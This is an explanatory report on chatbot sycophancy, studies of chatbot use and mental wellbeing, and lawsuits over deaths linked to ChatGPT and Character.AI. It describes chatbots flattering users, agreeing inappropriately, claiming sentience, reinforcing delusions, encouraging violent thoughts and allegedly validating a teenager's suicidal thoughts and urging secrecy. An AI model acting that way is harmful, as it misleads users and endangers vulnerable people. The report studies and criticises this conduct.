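Usage figures have a similar problem. Someone who returns to ChatGPT every day because nobody else agrees with him raises the figures as much as someone who returns because it is useful. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that some staff had questioned in 2023 why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important yardstick. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is probably true for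 most people.

The testers had the competence that effective challenge requires, but not the influence. There is a fair argument for overruling them. A company that stopped every update somebody found odd would release very little, and outsiders don't know how often the testers had disliked versions that turned out fine. But OpenAI could have tested the complaint by writing 300 bad ideas and counting how many each version praised. If the old version praised 25% of them and the new one 45%, the gap would be more than five standard errors, far too large to be chance. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

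### What staff knew and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI also had earlier warnings about harm to users. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, because the companion app Replika was using it. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning concerned another company's app and an older model, so it is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the harm from HH in particular.

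A more direct sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. Altman asked several deputies to look into it. The company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release review, offer volunteers an optional early trial, and explain known limitations with every update, however small. The first promise would have mattered most in April, because it makes complaints like the Model Behavior team's a formal part of the launch decision. OpenAI did not say who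 would have the authority to block a launch on these grounds.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was measurably less sycophantic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-results website, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* was reporting separate emotional-reliance tests for users under 18.

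The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent measurements of chatbot sycophancy vary too much for one figure to summarize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Without a user profile, the models agreed with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages. They agreed most often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Because every message invited inappropriate agreement, these rates overstate how often it happens in ordinary conversation.

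For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used software to find about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, its chatbot, what to do in their lives. The software classified 9% of them as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for relationship advice and 38% for spirituality. When the user pushed back, it was 18%, twice the rate in other conversations. Anthropic wrote training scenarios based on the pushback, then tested the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, by having it continue conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. On relationship advice, it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company acknowledged that it could not attribute the improvement to the new training data alone. The grader was another version of Claude, which may share some of the same blind spots.

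Sycophancy results also depend on whether researchers test a model through its API or its app. Most use the API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model, while the public uses the app, which adds instructions and safeguards. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both ways, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The apps were generally more sycophantic. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 65%. One test described the same quarrel from each side and counted how often a model told both parties they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this 82.3% of the time through the API but 43% in its app, the reverse of the general pattern.

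*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit, had already found differences between OpenAI's apps and APIs. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn towards conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. Through the API, GPT-5 produced about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August 2025, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. If a company tests a model once and then keeps updating it, the results may soon no longer describe the product.

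The best evidence against alarm comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments, charity and public policy, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations further from their first inclinations, apparently because its arguments also contained useful information. A more flattering version weakened this effect but didn't reverse it, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

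This counts against the idea that the market will keep pushing chatbots towards more flattery. It is consistent with the backlash against HH, but not with the A/B test that OpenAI relied on. The experiment involved only short exchanges about set problems, so it can't show what happens to a lonely person who talks to a sycophantic chatbot for hours every night, the situation that most worried OpenAI's critics.

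### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

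Removing GPT-4o and keeping it both harmed people. Removing it took away a model that people had come to depend on, and a higher-scoring replacement was little comfort to users who had lost a confidant. Keeping it left subscribers with a model that was more likely to reinforce delusions, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been the most at risk from it, though nobody has shown this.

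OpenAI tried to reduce the conflict by making later models warmer and letting users choose a personality. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite findings by other researchers that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying this was partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users by then, and 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. GPT-4o had also returned only for subscribers after August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

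OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were trying to recreate the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, and it remained available through the API. Using it through the API may be riskier. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues in autumn 2025, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app version referred users to outside help 40 times as often.

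## What trials and usage data show about chatbots and wellbeing

The sycophancy tests of GPT-4o and its successors measured what the models wrote. To find out how that affects users, researchers have to follow people for weeks or months and measure their loneliness, mood or symptoms. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published an early trial of this kind, using GPT-4o, in March 2025, a month before the update that made the model more flattering.

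### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, recruited 2,539 American adults online and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral, professional voice, and an engaging, more expressive voice. Some participants talked about whatever they liked. Others received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

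Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), contact with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Emotional dependence covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use covered compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. Participants' loneliness averaged 2.22 at the start. Their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, close to the minimum.

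Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, so differences between them at the end can be attributed to the chatbot or the topic. Those differences were small. Compared with text users, people who talked to the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower on loneliness and 0.07 lower on dependence, and people who talked to the engaging voice scored 0.03 and 0.11 lower. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with open-ended ones but lowered dependence by 0.06. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a gap of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the normal spread between people.

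Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, and the version people used affected how long they talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. The adjustment therefore compares fairly keen text users with average voice users, and these groups may differ in ways that random assignment had evened out.

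The more worrying results concern how long participants used the chatbot each day, which they chose themselves. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, people ended the month 0.03 points lonelier, 0.05 points lower on contact with others and 0.10 points more dependent. These are correlations, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers controlled for each person's starting score, but that can't account for events during the month, such as a break-up.

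The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, but Fang and colleagues acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 people, or 39% of those enrolled, completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, so a person who stopped because the chatbot upset them would not appear in the results. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

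### Heavy users outside the trial

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, without anyone reading them. The study then focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, each of whom had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

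Even among these heavy users, most showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' patterns stayed flat or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

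Such concentration means averages can hide harm to a small number of users. If one user in a hundred became one point lonelier and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.01, less than any of the differences between groups in the trial. Each of the nine groups had about 109 people, so about one person in each would be affected.

The two studies also show how easily usage data can mislead about causes, such as whether a human-sounding voice draws people in. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 real conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users had the more emotional conversations. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

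### Trials that found no average effect

Later trials had better comparisons. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, but with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

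A much larger British trial could detect smaller effects. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal calculations of an open model from Meta to produce five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, confided and acted like a friend. Each of 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

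The warmer versions made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with the colder ones. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a large average benefit or harm over four weeks is very unlikely. The estimate for social health was 0.04, with an interval that also included zero.

Users of the warmer versions of the chatbot scored about 6 points higher, out of 100, on both sadness when conversations ended and wanting AI companionship in future. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold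 one, one more would show this pattern, or one more for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. The classification comes from participants' own ratings and is not a clinical diagnosis, but warmth was randomly assigned, so this is some of the best evidence that a design choice can cause attachment.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell when the model became too friendly. The team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly over halfway to that peak. If companies keep making models warmer, attachment should rise for a while, unless users start to find the friendliness off-putting.

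Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic at random. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have done harm, because compared with people who had a single conversation, the personal group stayed about the same while the politics group improved. This second comparison is weaker, since participants were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

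The British result partly contradicts the American trial, in which users of the engaging voice showed less dependence than text users. But the American trial compared voice with typing, while the British one compared warmer and colder versions of the same text model. Neither found that a more emotional chatbot made the average user much lonelier.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates what percentage of users in a given week show signs of possible psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental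 health conversations* uses the same figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a wider definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

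To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real user conversations for matches. The company called the results an initial analysis that might change substantially. Its main warning was that when events are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so the true share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania could be well below or above the published 0.07%. If 200,000 of the 800 million users (0.025%) really show such signs, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users would flag 160,000 real cases and about 400,000 false ones. That total of 560,000 is 0.07% of users, but the true number is only about a third of it. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but missed half of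 the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT makes people ill, because many of its 800 million users will be ill for other reasons. OpenAI did not compare its users with the general population, and such a comparison is hard to construct. Roughly 1.5% of American adults report in surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each was in danger for one week, about 0.03% would be in danger in any given week; if each was in danger for three months, nearly 0.4% would be. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, but it covers users worldwide and only those who told a chatbot. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT users are at higher or lower risk than other people.

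OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the better answers helped users.

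### Delusions in clinical records and chat logs

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the illness worse. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of them, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and eating disorders. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

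Those 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's covers possible symptoms among all users in one week. The Danish figure is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called it "the tip of the iceberg" but said it does not prove a causal link.

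Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Their claim that this "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% is too generous, because the figures differ fivefold and have incompatible denominators.

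Their details about the patients are more useful. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used a chatbot harmlessly. This may mean that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, though doctors also tend to ask new patients more questions. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Twenty-four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the concern about sycophancy. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, so doctors would have seen more cases even if the model had stayed the same.

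Case reports show how hard it is to establish the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but his doctors did not consider it the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis.

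*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories, and on a sample of 560 it agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another. The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

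These logs are good evidence that chatbots have reinforced particular people's delusions, because they record what the chatbots said. They can't show how often this happens, since the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and excluded logs without delusions. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for just as long and stayed well. If chatbots flatter those people in 80% of messages too, flattery alone doesn't explain who becomes ill.

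### Companion apps and teenagers

Companion apps offer characters to befriend or date, and their most devoted users talk to these characters for far longer than any trial has required. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and that less interaction with other people accounts for the link. This does not show that the companionship caused the lower wellbeing, because something else could have both made people withdraw from friends and lowered their wellbeing.

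The two largest trials enrolled only adults, though many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey in which 25% of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for mental health support. Moore and colleagues cite American surveys in which 13% of teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used it for companionship. Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain much of the variation.

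Clinical evidence on this age group is mostly single cases. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and hallucinations when her parents brought her to a London emergency department. They had found thousands of messages, starting three months earlier, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers and assured her that a romantic interest returned her feelings. She had a fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors also had to investigate physical causes.

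### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from chatbots built for treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a generative AI therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting no treatment. Østergaard has said he is not impressed by the trials so far and wants chatbots tested as rigorously as other treatments. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, rates the evidence that therapy chatbots give short-term relief as stronger than the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness.

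Some studies of loneliness are nonetheless encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. People who enjoy the speaker may be more likely to keep using it, so this study has the same weakness as those that find harm. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely at the next survey, but also became more anxious about socialising, which predicted more loneliness later. The benefit was larger and the harm smaller for students with good support from real people. If that pattern is general, people who most need company would benefit least from chatbots.

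### What would settle the question of cause

A randomised trial could settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, but it would have to be very large. Suppose that 3 adults in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year and that regular chatbot use doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group for a year, and one group would have to give up chatbots. A smaller trial with an untreated group could still measure loneliness and mood. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) piloted one in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only.

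For rare illnesses, a case-control study would be more practical. Researchers would recruit several hundred people with a first psychotic episode and several hundred healthy people of the same age and background. With participants' consent, they would obtain chat logs from before the symptoms began. If heavy use was much more common among the patients, that would be strong evidence that it contributes to psychosis, though not proof, because early psychosis can itself make people withdraw and talk to a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues also want future studies to include chat logs.

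Chatbot companies could find out whether one version of a model leads to more crises than another by assigning users to each at random and comparing them. OpenAI already runs randomized comparisons when it tests updates. To detect a one-fifth fall in its weekly rate of psychosis or mania signals, it would need about 500,000 users in each group, or 0.13% of ChatGPT's weekly users in total. These signals would be an imperfect measure, because a warmer model might lead people to reveal more without making them any worse. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which would limit the test to volunteers. But a company that tries a new personality on some of its users is already running such an experiment. When OpenAI did this in April 2025, it recorded users' ratings and how often they came back.

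## The lawsuits over deaths and mental-health harm

Researchers can't yet say how often chatbots make people ill, but courts have to decide whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Families and users have brought dozens of such cases since October 2024, mostly against OpenAI, and nine state governments have sued OpenAI over similar harm. Nearly everything the plaintiffs say about the conversations is still an allegation. The first prominent case ended in a settlement, and no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a death.

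### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the suits rely on product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous products. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

California courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, whose case is the best known, rely on this test, according to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

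Suppose a chatbot company could pass users in crisis to a trained person, at a cost of $25 million a year. American transport regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million. If the change would prevent one death a year, a jury that compared these figures would accept the existing design. If it would prevent five, the benefit would be $65 million, and the jury would find the design defective. Real juries don't do such sums, but the example shows how much the verdict can depend on the number of deaths prevented, which nobody knows. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, so that kind of uncertainty hurts the company.

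A company can also be liable for failure to warn users of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise. Negligence is the broader claim that the company did not take reasonable care. It concerns the company's conduct rather than the state of the product, so it can apply to a service too.

The plaintiff must also prove causation. In California the chatbot must have been a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one but not necessarily the only one. Plaintiffs can rarely prove this with statistics alone. If heavy use multiplies the risk of a crisis by r, the chance that it was responsible for a given heavy user's crisis is 1 − 1/r. That chance is 33% if the risk is 1.5 times as high, and it exceeds 50% only if the risk more than doubles. Some courts use that doubling as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals, but no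 study has measured r for chatbots. These plaintiffs do have a written record of the exposure, which people who blame a chemical for a cancer lack.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, including one based on a Game of Thrones character. Garcia alleged that the app drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship and did not respond properly when he mentioned suicide. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed their technology.

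Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge, Anne Conway, ruled in May 2025 that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company also argued that it provided a service, but Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. A claim that the app didn't check users' ages could therefore go ahead as a product claim, while a complaint about the ideas a character expressed would have been much harder to bring.

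National Law Review reports that the court determined in this ruling that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question "remained open". The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Conway was only deciding whether to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether the law would allow the claim. Character Technologies could have contested the point again at trial.

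In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Garcia's case had been heading for trial that November. Other judges can adopt Judge Conway's reasoning, but it doesn't bind them, and no higher court has reviewed it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they say he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it more than in anyone else. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

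The Raines bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices. The other two are a wrongful death claim, which compensates the parents, and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users.

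In their design argument, the Raines write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They blame its memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. Engineers would normally record most of these as features that worked. The Raines also allege that Altman personally rushed GPT-4o's release in 2024 and bypassed safety procedures.

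OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death was a tragedy but that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

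The evidence of earlier risk factors bears on causation and may persuade a jury that Adam would have died anyway. It is a weaker answer to the design claims, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who have suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had estimated a month earlier that more than a million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The 100 prompts to seek help could support either side. They show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but they average one every two days over about seven months, which suggests that the software repeatedly detected a crisis and the conversation carried on. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Both sides have quoted selectively from the same chats, and OpenAI filed its fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders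 can't judge what the complete chats show.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (reprinted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). This looks like the weakest part of the reply. In California minors can usually cancel their contracts, and misuse is a full defence to strict liability only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. A rule that forbids a use is fairly good evidence that the company foresaw it. A jury could still reduce the damages by assigning Adam some of the fault, although many juries would hesitate to blame a 16-year-old.

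### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Their lawyers then asked for one judge to hear these cases and the Raines' case. Five of the eight cases involved the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of those five, the plaintiffs also argued negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. They cited a statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide.

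On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 cases in San Francisco Superior Court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own case, while one judge handles shared work such as the exchange of documents. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank that represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. The order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued first, and coordination put their case on hold until a trial judge took over.

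The group of suits before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date.

The Lebanese case may be harder for OpenAI to answer than the Raines'. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family is right about his history, OpenAI can't point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam. His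 most serious conversations took place in late March and April, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the company can't easily blame a withdrawn model.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the coordinated cases. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail. Negligence claims could survive, so National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes too far in saying the point would decide the cases.

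Courts have disagreed over similar arguments about social media. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook connects people, which makes it more like a service than a product. Later that year a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed function was a product. The second approach suits the families better, because they can challenge ChatGPT's memory feature or its lack of age checks without asking the court to classify ChatGPT as a whole.

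Social media companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from suits over what other people post. It helps chatbot makers less, because ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. Courts have begun to separate design from content even for social media. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff whatever content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The families suing OpenAI may find that argument harder to make, because a chatbot's warmth and flattery consist of the words it produces, whereas an endless feed is separate from the posts in it. OpenAI can say that a claim about warmth or flattery is a claim about speech.

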